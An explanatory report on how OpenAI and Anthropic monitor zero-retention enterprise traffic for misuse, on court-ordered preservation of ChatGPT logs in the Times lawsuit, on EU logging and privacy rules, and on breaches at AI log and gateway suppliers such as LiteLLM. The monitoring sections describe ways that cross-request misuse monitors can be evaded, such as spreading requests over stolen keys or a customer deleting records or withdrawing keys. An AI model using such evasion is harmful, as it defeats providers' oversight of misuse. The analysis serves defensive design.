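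Ten days later, the system receives a request for a way to keep a remote connection to a server open without setting off the security software. It stores this exchange too. The monitoring software then finds the earlier record through the index, decrypts both with the help of the bank's key system, and analyzes them together. OpenAI receives a label for the type of activity and a severity, while the bank receives the full alert. If the second request had come five weeks after the first, the first record would have expired.

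The bank's analysts now have to find out who sent the requests. They check which key the sender used, which machine normally uses that key, and whether the developers' own traces show the same questions. If the traces don't show them, someone outside has probably stolen the key. The bank cancels the key and starts looking for the leak. It might also check its own servers, because it uses the file-transfer program and the thief may well be planning to attack it.

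The requests could also have come from security testers the bank pays to attack its own systems. OpenAI may then have already restricted the account because the label looked serious, and its staff can't open the conversation to see that it was a test. The bank can appeal, but its best evidence is the text it wanted to keep private, which may include details of unpatched flaws in a payments system. Under the older kind of monitoring, a reviewer at the provider could have read the exchange and cleared it within minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers are still useful for removing false alarms.

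If the bank used Claude with EFS, the alert would arrive in the bank's own queue as a Safety Case. The bank's staff would decide whether the activity was a test or a theft. If nobody read the queue over a holiday, the stolen key might keep working. Anthropic's announcement describes the flags as going "directly to the customer" and does not mention Anthropic receiving a copy.

In both designs, the alert gives analysts only a starting point. In *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article from the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research points out that OpenAI's system detects misuse but does not give companies a forensic record. Gogia thinks zero retention moves the work of investigation to the customer without reducing it. A bank that has also switched off its local transcripts and telemetry may have little evidence beyond the alert.

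### Software can read what staff cannot

Both companies promise that their employees can't see the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that the provider's software still has to decrypt and read the text. Customer-managed keys don't change this, because the customer has to let the software use the key or the monitoring stops. A provider could in principle update the software to look for more things or report more of what it finds. As of early September, neither company had disclosed its criteria for judging something to be unsafe or a cyberattack.

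Part of the reply is that the provider's software already reads every prompt. A model can't answer an encrypted question, so even under strict zero data retention (ZDR), the text passes through the provider's servers in readable form. Customer-held storage also lets the software go back and read last week's text. That is a real increase in access, but a smaller one than going from reading nothing to reading everything.

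The customer can also set its own access policies and keep its own audit logs, so it should be able to see how often the monitoring software opens its records and ask about any sudden jump. It can withdraw the key if it wants to end access. These controls don't show what the software does with the text after decrypting it. For that, the customer would need proof of which program is running, which some protected hardware can provide.

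Under EFS on Bedrock or Google's managed service, Amazon or Google controls the software that reads the records, so the cloud company's systems can still read the text. Banks that already keep their data with one of these companies would not have to trust anyone new, which may matter more to them than any particular encryption scheme.

The promise about staff may also have exceptions. Anthropic published a statement from a customer organisation whose members helped to define what the automated review can see and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". This could mean the customer's own reviewers. If it means Anthropic's staff, the announcement doesn't list the conditions under which they can look.

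### When the customer is the wrongdoer

A customer will investigate its own alerts honestly only if it has nothing to hide. If the bank's key has been stolen, the bank is a victim and will want to know, but a company that is using the model to break into its competitors will close the case and perhaps change its methods.

OpenAI's design partly addresses this, because the company learns the category and severity of each alert and can act without the customer's cooperation. An account that produces repeated severe cyber alerts will presumably lose access, whatever its owner says about them. OpenAI can also move the customer to Safety Retention and have its staff read what the classifiers flag. But it has to notify the customer in advance, which gives a guilty customer time to stop or switch providers.

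A dishonest customer could also tamper with the store by deleting records early or withdrawing the key. OpenAI should notice deleted records because its index lists them, and a withdrawn key because its decryption requests would fail. The announcement doesn't cover how OpenAI would respond. The obvious response would be to suspend the account, since monitoring would be voluntary without a penalty of that kind.

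Anthropic's answer is less clear. If flags go only to the customer, cross-request monitoring under EFS gives Anthropic no way to stop a customer who ignores them, though Anthropic may have other ways to do so. Anthropic says that for the eligible customers who have had temporary ZDR on its newest models, its classifiers still screen requests in real time and its enforcement systems still cover all traffic. It presumably does the same under EFS. Those systems can block a single blatant request, but they are weak against the slow attacks that were Anthropic's reason for storing text.

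The objection applies to fewer customers than it might seem to, because both companies offer these arrangements only to organisations they have approved. Everyone else's requests remain subject to ordinary retention. A hacking group like GTG-10007 would have trouble qualifying for EFS under its own name or a false one. It would more likely use keys stolen from companies that had qualified, and those companies would want the alert.

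However, the French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's September report rotated requests among keys stolen from different owners. If each owner's records are stored separately, each store holds only part of the attack, perhaps too little to trigger an alert. Both companies cite activity spread across accounts as a reason for their designs, but neither explains in its announcement whether the software can compare different customers' records. OpenAI could at least compare the labels it receives and notice, for example, that six customers had similar alerts in the same week. Anthropic can't do this if it receives no labels.

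Investigators also lose material. Anthropic's September report gave the number of targets in several operations and described what the attackers took. A provider that holds only categories and severities could not write such a report or warn the intended victims, who have no contract with the provider or the customer and cannot influence where the records are kept.

### Another store to protect

A bank with strict ZDR has no lasting record of its prompts at the provider. If it signs up for customer-held storage, it keeps up to a month of prompts in its own cloud account, including any source code and passwords its agents have read. A thief who gets into that account, or a court that orders the bank to produce its records, may obtain prompts that would not otherwise have been stored. Convective warns companies that their own access controls and retention rules must cover these records, even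 though the service is called "zero data retention".

Many of the customers wanted to hold the records themselves. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, welcomed a design in which "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Large banks already protect account data and trading records in the same way, and they would rather rely on their own security than on a supplier's. Because the records are encrypted, a thief who copies the files also needs access to the customer's key system to read them.

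A provider that stores every customer's text is a single, very valuable target for attackers, but it has a large security team to defend it. If customers hold their own records, a break-in exposes only one company, though some companies will protect their data badly. The customers who helped Anthropic with its design included every US bank that regulators class as globally important, but a law firm with 40 employees and one IT manager might be safer leaving its records with Anthropic and choosing only the option that keeps Anthropic's reviewers from seeing them.

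The design also needs a new connection, because the monitoring software must fetch records from the customer's storage and use the customer's key system. An attacker who took over the provider's side of that connection might reach the stores of many customers at once. This danger of entry partly undoes the advantage of keeping the stores separate. In its instructions for customer-managed keys, OpenAI tells customers to create a new key for this purpose rather than reuse one that protects their production systems. If the bank does this and is equally careful with the storage permissions, a break-in through the connection would expose the AI records but not the rest of the bank's data.

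OpenAI's rule against early deletion also stops customers from shrinking the store at will. A bank that finds a client's medical file in its records on day 3 may have to keep it until day 30. The rule keeps requests available for a monitor to compare, but the bank must still protect the file and can't delete it early, which would be the simplest way to do so.

### Twelve weeks without the new system

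Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR while it finished EFS, and it later added Fable 5.2. Twelve weeks passed between the announcement and the report of the public beta. A critic could reasonably conclude that stored records were never as necessary as Anthropic had claimed, or that Anthropic gave up some safety to keep its customers.

Anthropic lets the customers use ZDR only for their own internal business applications, although certain products built on Claude may offer it to their own eligible business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. Restricting ZDR to internal use lowers one risk, since members of the public can't probe the model through the bank's website. It does little about stolen keys, because a thief isn't bound by the bank's contract.

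The arrangement could still be defensible if these customers would otherwise have stayed on older models under ZDR or gone to OpenAI, since Anthropic would have had no cross-request monitoring of them in either case. The arrangement gave them access to stronger models in the meantime, so its added risk depends on how much more harm someone who had got into a bank's account could do with those models. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of that extra harm.

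OpenAI had a similar gap but drew less criticism for it because it had never made storage a condition. It kept offering ZDR while the new system was in testing, and its documentation still lists ordinary ZDR alongside the version with Private Safety Processing. For customers on ordinary ZDR, OpenAI is in much the same position as Anthropic was with its eligible customers that autumn.

### What outsiders have checked

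Neither company had published an independent audit of its design by early September, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, and Pogorelec's report on the November beta mentions none. OpenAI has since released its implementation guide and a technical white paper, so its customers know much more than they did in August. But these are the company's own descriptions and can't show that the software behaves as described. When OpenAI first previewed the system, Gogia similarly said that the design was feasible, since security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation, but that verifying it would be difficult.

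On its own, a customer can check its storage account to see what the system writes there and when the records expire, and it can send harmless test requests to see whether an alert arrives and what it contains. The customer can't confirm that the provider deleted its temporary copy, or that OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity. An auditor with access to the provider's code and servers could test both.

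Customers can't measure how well the monitoring works, since a month without alerts may mean that nobody attacked them or that the software missed the attacks. An auditor could stage attacks over several weeks and across several accounts, then report how many set off an alert. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such results.

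## Courts and laws that require AI logs to be kept or deleted

A court or legislature can override a provider's promise to delete data. For several months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep conversations that its users had deleted, because a New York court thought they might be evidence. In Europe, the AI Act will require operators of certain systems to keep logs for at least six months, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data those logs may contain and how long it may be kept.

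### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles. The Times and the publishers that later joined it also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and records of what ChatGPT wrote are the best evidence for or against that claim. OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it within 30 days. Text that developers send through the API, which connects the model to their own software, expires automatically after 30 days.

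In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused, but she asked OpenAI whether it could set the deleted chats aside or anonymise them. By May she still had no clear answer. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

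In a further *Order* (2025) three days later, Wang repeated a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January, in which someone uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. She was worried that if many people did that, the surviving chats would make copying look rarer than it was.

In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had no evidence of anyone behaving this way. It already had tens of billions of conversations to sample, and it calculated from the publishers' own figures that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted kept was irrelevant to their claims. Users tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, finances and relationships partly because they can delete the conversation afterwards. OpenAI also pointed out that API customers can't delete individual logs early, so Wang's hypothetical could hardly apply to them.

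That last argument seems strong, but on 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the whole order in place, including its coverage of the API. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be infringing copyright.

Wang had asked for a way to check whether the deleted chats differed from the others, and in late May she endorsed a sampling plan that OpenAI proposed. But copying may be too rare for a small sample to show a difference. OpenAI's expert later found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 deleted chats would probably contain none. If people who deleted their chats were ten times as likely to have copied an article, it would contain about one. To test Wang's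 suspicion reliably, OpenAI would have had to keep millions of chats that people had asked it to delete.

### Who was covered, and for how long

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a Zero Data Retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu plan for universities, or API customers using ZDR.

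The order did not affect ZDR customers because it told OpenAI to stop deleting records, and OpenAI never makes a lasting record of what these customers send. The court excluded Enterprise at a hearing on 27 May. MediaPost quotes a letter in which the publishers complain that OpenAI denied having "possession, custody, or control" of the Enterprise logs, which is the usual test in US courts for who has to hand over a document.

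Developers commonly build agents on the API, so the order affected agents too. If the bank in the earlier example had run its coding agent through OpenAI's API that summer without ZDR, OpenAI would have had to keep the requests containing the database password long after the usual 30 days.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving output from accounts linked to a list of website domains, many of them obscure news sites. The publishers chose the domains, presumably because they suspect some of the sites of using ChatGPT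 to rewrite the publishers' articles.

In October 2025, OpenAI said that the remaining data dated from April to September of that year and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it. The company did not intend to give this data to the Times or the court "at this time".

### The 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to see chats that OpenAI had kept as part of its normal operations. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's offer. The two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant conversations.

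In its brief of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) described a narrower search, in which software would look for strings of words that matched the publishers' articles and OpenAI would hand over the matching conversations. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, so the search would have found about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For everything else, the parties could have used labels produced by classifiers, without reading the text.

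Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs after removing identifying details. She considered even the conversations without copying relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people ordinarily do with ChatGPT. This is a fair point, since if a company argues that copying is rare, the other side should be able to check the total number of conversations as well as those that contain copying. Stein upheld the decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

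It is less clear whether removing identifying details protects anyone. OpenAI told the court that its process removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers but leaves in what users write about their immigration status or trading strategy. It also said the court had let the Times keep its employees' chat logs private. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that the ruling should scare even people who hope the news organisations win.

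The publishers, by contrast, allege that OpenAI redacted far too much, including conversations in which users asked for news content and the web addresses of the publishers' own articles. Both complaints may be justified, because software that searches for identifiers will delete a web address that is evidence and miss a story whose details could only have come from one person.

### Where the litigation stands

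In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She postponed deciding whether to penalise the company.

The publishers asked again on 9 July. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI falsely told the court it could not search its logs, and that it deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them. They also say it replaced millions of the chats they had selected. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes the Daily News's lawyer accusing the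 company of "hiding and destroying evidence".

OpenAI responded in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practice in a hard-fought case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Some of what the publishers call destruction may be API logs expiring after 30 days. That would not necessarily excuse OpenAI, because a company that expects a lawsuit may have to suspend its normal deletions.

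OpenAI is using the sample in its own defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises the October brief, which gives the figure of 24 verbatim copies. The publishers could also use that number, since the same rate would mean about 12,000 copies in 10 billion conversations. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide issues without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

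### The incentive to store nothing

Businesses watching this case would notice that the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Willison called the order a massive competitive disadvantage for OpenAI and thought paying API customers might well move to providers not covered by it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* describes organisations rushing to adopt ZDR agreements.

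Companies have an incentive to store no prompts at all, which goes further than a general preference for short retention. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have preserved for a lawsuit, but the rule does not require anyone to create records. A company that stores prompts for 30 days may have to stop deleting them when someone sues, and it can avoid this by never storing them. The court was trying to protect evidence in a copyright case, but it gave businesses a reason to choose zero storage, which leaves providers least able to spot misuse spread over many requests.

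ZDR only empties the provider's store, though. If the bank keeps its own agent traces, somebody suing the bank can ask for those.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also gives manufacturers a reason to keep logs, because without them they could lose a case they might otherwise have won. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can rebut this. The court must presume the same if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's recitals give a missing logging function as an example of such a breach.

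### What the AI Act and the GDPR require

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency medicine. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its use by the deployer, or operator.

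Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, each for the logs it controls. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The provider is whoever puts the finished system on the market, which may be a software company that pays to use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. A ZDR agreement with the model's developer therefore doesn't break the rule if the finished system keeps its own log.

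EU legislators required logs so that authorities could trace how a system performed, in order to check its compliance and monitor it in use (recital 71 of the AI Act). Logs matter more for a language model than for most machines. Investigators can test a failed brake, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently when they run it again, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

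These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed it that year through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Once the rules apply, a breach of the logging duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

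The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose (Article 5(1)(c), data minimisation) and forbids keeping it in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires (Article 5(1)(e), storage limitation). Neither provision sets a specific time limit. Privacy regulators do not object to logging itself. In 2021 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, recommended keeping records of users' activity in a system for six months to a year.

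In December 2026, a hospital that keeps AI logs has to justify doing so under the GDPR and cannot yet cite the AI Act as the reason. It would have to rely on other grounds, such as patient safety, system security or the rules for medical devices.

### A triage agent's log

Suppose that in January 2029 a German hospital's emergency department starts using a new agent to question arriving patients on a tablet. The agent looks up their records and proposes how urgently a doctor should see them, and a nurse accepts or changes the proposal. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and the software may also count as a medical device. By 2029 the Act's logging duties apply in either case.

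A 58-year-old man arrives with jaw pain and nausea. The agent requests his latest electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but the request times out. The agent proposes level 4 of 5, and the nurse agrees. Two hours later, the man has a heart attack in the waiting room. Under EU rules for medical devices, the manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if the patient dies. Investigators must quickly find out whether the agent received the ECG, whether it misunderstood the man's answers, and whether the nurse had any warning that data was missing.

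Suppose the hospital saves the full agent trace as a single file. The file contains the timeout, but also the man's name, his insurance number and his treatment for depression in 2019, which the agent read because it opened his whole history. The table lists the file's parts.

| Field | Use after the accident | What data minimisation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Time, run number, model and software version | Reconstructs the sequence and finds other patients who used the same version | Little change, though a time can help to identify a patient |
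| Name, date of birth, insurance number | Connects the run to the patient | Replace with a pseudonym and keep the link elsewhere |
| Each tool call and its result code | Shows that the ECG never arrived | Keep the code and a reference to the document, without its contents |
| ECG, medication list, earlier diagnoses | Shows what the agent knew | Leave in the patient's record and log which version the agent opened |
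| The patient's answers and the agent's replies | Shows whether the agent misread an answer | Keep apart from the event log, with very few readers |
| Proposed urgency and the nurse's decision | Shows who decided what | Keep, with a staff pseudonym |
| Treatment for depression | None in this case | Leave out, and stop the agent opening it without a reason |

Article 12 lists required log fields for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. It lists none for a triage system, so the hospital and its supplier have to work out which events are relevant. They can therefore log that the agent opened a document and leave the document's contents out of the log.

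The log doesn't need its own copy of the ECG, because German law already requires hospitals to keep patient records for ten years after treatment ends. But the log's reference must point to a fixed version of the record, because if a doctor corrects the medication list the next morning and the old version disappears, investigators will see a list that the agent never read.

### Pseudonyms, separate storage and deletion dates

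Replacing a patient's name with a pseudonym helps with data minimisation, but the GDPR still applies to the log. The log remains personal data as long as the hospital can link the pseudonym to the patient, which it has to be able to do after an accident. Pseudonyms work poorly for the patient's own words, as OpenAI argued about the 20 million chats. For example, a man who tells the agent that he felt ill while conducting the city's orchestra has identified himself without giving his name.

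Storing the conversation separately limits who can read it, but it doesn't mean either record will be deleted sooner. A forgotten second database would be worse than a single file with a deletion date.

A fixed deletion date can satisfy both laws if it falls after the six-month minimum and the hospital can justify any extra time. If the hospital deletes each run after seven months, the man's log from 10 January would expire on 10 August. If his family complains in March, the hospital copies his run into an incident file with its own deletion date, and everyone else's logs expire on schedule. A department that sees 150 patients a day would have about 32,000 runs stored at any time and would need to keep only his for longer. By contrast, the order against OpenAI covered everybody's deleted chats on the affected services, because nobody could tell in advance which ones mattered.

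The hospital has to build in, from the start, a way to find one patient's run and suspend deletion for that run alone. It also has to be able to delete the backups, perhaps by encrypting each run separately and destroying its key. Used together, these measures should satisfy both laws for the event log, though none would do so alone.

### Where the laws really conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the AI Act and the GDPR comes from storing everything in a single file. The Act's six-month minimum is meant to preserve events like the timeout, but if the timeout and the depression treatment are in the same record, the hospital can't delete one without the other. Once the hospital separates them, the GDPR allows it to keep what the Act requires. Article 6(1)(c) allows processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation, and Article 9(2)(i) allows the use of health data for the safety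 of care and medical devices where EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. If the man asks the hospital in February to erase his data, Article 17(3)(b) lets it keep the events that the AI Act requires, but not any data the Act doesn't require.

The rules are less clear about the patient's own words. If the system automatically records the conversation, the recording is arguably one of the logs that Articles 19 and 26 require to be kept for six months. A data protection officer could answer that data protection law takes precedence over the Act and that 30 days is enough for most conversations. The wording supports either reading. Until a court or regulator rules on this, the cautious course is to decide before launch whether the conversation is necessary for investigating accidents, and to switch off its recording if it isn't.

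The New York order conflicted with European law more directly. Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, a legal obligation can justify processing personal data only if it comes from the EU or a member state, so OpenAI could not cite Wang's order as a legal obligation to keep a Spanish user's deleted chat. It might have relied on Article 17(3)(e), which makes an exception for data necessary to legal claims, but it is uncertain whether that exception covers billions of chats by people unconnected to the case. OpenAI's own page on the order did not directly say whether it violated the GDPR, only that the company had to follow the law and was challenging the demand. The October agreement removed most of the conflict by releasing European data from the preservation requirement. Some conflict remains because the publishers' list of domains includes Spanish sites, and OpenAI must save output from accounts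 linked to those domains wherever the user is.

Better log design would not have helped OpenAI here, but the hospital can reduce its own exposure by arranging zero data retention (ZDR) with its American model provider and keeping the triage log itself. The provider would then have little to preserve under a US order, and the hospital would still have the log that the AI Act requires.

Accident victims can also discover their claims after the logs have been deleted. The Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A seven-month log will have expired by then, but keeping every patient's conversation for years in case one of them sues would be hard to defend as necessary. The hospital can copy a few lines into the man's medical record, such as the proposed urgency, the software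 version, the missing ECG and the nurse's decision, and these will be kept for ten years. They won't be enough if the dispute depends on what he told the tablet about his jaw.

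## Break-ins and leaks through analytics, log databases and gateways

The publishers suing OpenAI needed a judge's order to read its users' chats. Other outsiders have gained access to AI companies' records without a court order, because someone had left the records unprotected or tampered with the software that handles them.

### DeepSeek's open log database

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was attracting attention for R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked how well DeepSeek protected its systems from outsiders. They found about 30 of its web addresses, most of which led to ordinary pages, such as a status page and the API documentation. Within minutes, they also found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password.

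One table contained more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They included users' chats, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems, all in plain text. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, two days before Fortune (2025) covered them.

DeepSeek's engineers presumably kept the log for the usual reason, to find out why requests failed or ran slowly. A password would have protected the whole log, while a 30-day retention limit would have deleted none of it, because the oldest entries were only about three weeks old. A seven-day limit would have deleted roughly two thirds of the days but probably a smaller share of the chats, since DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January and its traffic was growing quickly.

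Anyone who opened the database had full control of it and could have read, changed or deleted entries. Wiz only listed what was there and didn't report whether anyone had found the database earlier. DeepSeek would have needed records stored elsewhere, such as network logs, to determine that reliably, because an intruder could have erased the evidence in the database.

Even organisations that focus on security can leave systems exposed by accident. In May 2026, attackers probing the systems of the AI evaluator METR tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had unintentionally left open. The attempt failed, but METR counted it as a near miss and increased its spending on security.

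### Mixpanel and OpenAI's customer details

A company can protect its own databases well and still lose data it has given to a supplier. OpenAI used Mixpanel, a web analytics company, to study how developers used the website where they manage their API accounts. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company detected a wave of fraudulent text messages on 8 November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that hackers had used such a message to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems.

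OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had exported a dataset. Both dates could be right if Mixpanel spotted the messages first and the export a day later. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it shared the affected data. OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

The dataset may have included developers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, the sites that had referred them, and their user or organisation IDs. It contained no prompts, responses, passwords or API keys. OpenAI at first described the people affected as API users. In December, it said they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent in help requests or logged in to the developer site.

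An attacker could use this list to trick the people who manage their employers' API accounts, though the leak sounds mild next to DeepSeek's chat logs. A fake email looks more convincing when it includes the right organisation ID, and if it works, the attacker may still get an API key. OpenAI warned its customers about such emails but saw no need for them to replace their keys.

OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its production services and then stopped using the company altogether. It also began reviewing its other suppliers. These steps did not recover the data the attackers had taken. OpenAI lost little oversight by dropping Mixpanel, which measured how people used a website, because it had other records for catching misuse of its models.

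A different design could have kept the analytics and made the theft less useful. An analytics company has to tell visitors apart to count how many developers give up halfway through a form, but a random number for each visitor is enough. If only OpenAI had held the list matching numbers to names, the attackers would have got browser versions and rough locations, but no email addresses to write to.

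### Tracing services that hold keys to the models

Suppliers that trace or test AI agents can hold more dangerous material. Besides the agents' prompts and tool results, many store keys to AI models, which they use to have a second model grade the agents' answers.

In May 2026, hackers got into an Amazon cloud account belonging to one such supplier, Braintrust, and reached the AI provider keys stored with the company. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Braintrust discovered this on 4 May, after someone reported suspicious behaviour. The next day, it emailed its customers and urged them to replace any keys the hackers might have taken.

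Something similar happened that October at Comet, whose Opik software tests and monitors AI applications. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an intruder used a key from an inactive account to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces. A flaw in Opik's settings then let the intruder take 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Comet says no customer data or keys were affected.

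Comet learned of the theft from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity, which supports the argument that a provider can sometimes spot a stolen key before its owner does. Brinsa doesn't report what the provider had seen, and a sudden jump in traffic from an unfamiliar place would look odd even without reading any prompts, so the case doesn't show how much the provider has to store.

The breach did not affect customers who ran Opik on their own servers, so the bank in the earlier examples might decide to do the same. But Brinsa points out that the open-source version of Opik has its login switched off by default. It treats anyone who can reach it as an authorised user, so the bank could repeat DeepSeek's mistake.

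### How attackers turned LiteLLM against its users

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives a company's programs one connection to more than 100 AI models. It routes each request, adds up the cost and can log the text. It needs the company's keys for its AI providers, and it often runs on servers that hold other credentials. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

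The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their build process to check software for known weaknesses. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that the developers had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, and the build system ran a version that attackers had tampered with. All the build steps shared one environment, which also contained the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy did not need these passwords to scan code, but the tampered version gave the attackers access to them.

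On 24 March 2026, the attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM to the PyPI registry. Both contained malware that searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own. In the second version, the malware ran whenever any Python program started. On servers managed with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, it also tried to copy all the stored secrets and install a back door on every machine.

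The company FutureSearch found the malware by luck. An engineer's laptop had downloaded LiteLLM because a code editor plugin depended on it, six minutes after the attackers uploaded the second version, according to a timeline by FutureSearch (2026). A bug made the malware start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes were running and the laptop froze. The engineer restarted it and used Claude Code to look for the cause. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) then warned other users, but hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion on GitHub. Many of the same accounts had earlier drowned out warnings about Trivy, according to an analysis cited in FutureSearch's follow-up.

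LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, but at the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been only about 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, even if every user had fetched the newest version. In 152 minutes there would have been about 258,000, which implies that a little under half of them fetched whatever version was newest.

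The rest were safe because they had pinned an older version. Companies that used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the whole program, were also safe because its builders had pinned the components.

Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). The hacking gang Lapsus$ said it had obtained hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately respond to questions about that claim, according to The Record.

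### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM's team replaced its credentials and started to separate the build steps. It also moved to short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its releases so that users could check where they came from, but attackers got in another way in October.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the second compromise to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. The key opened an internal tool that the company used to run AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file, but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

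On 21 October, LiteLLM's release system built, signed and published a malicious version. The signature was genuine, but a signature only confirms who built a release, not that its code is safe. The system also published the version as a container image, the format that had protected customers in March. Customers who stayed on earlier versions were again safe, and so were those on the separate enterprise release.

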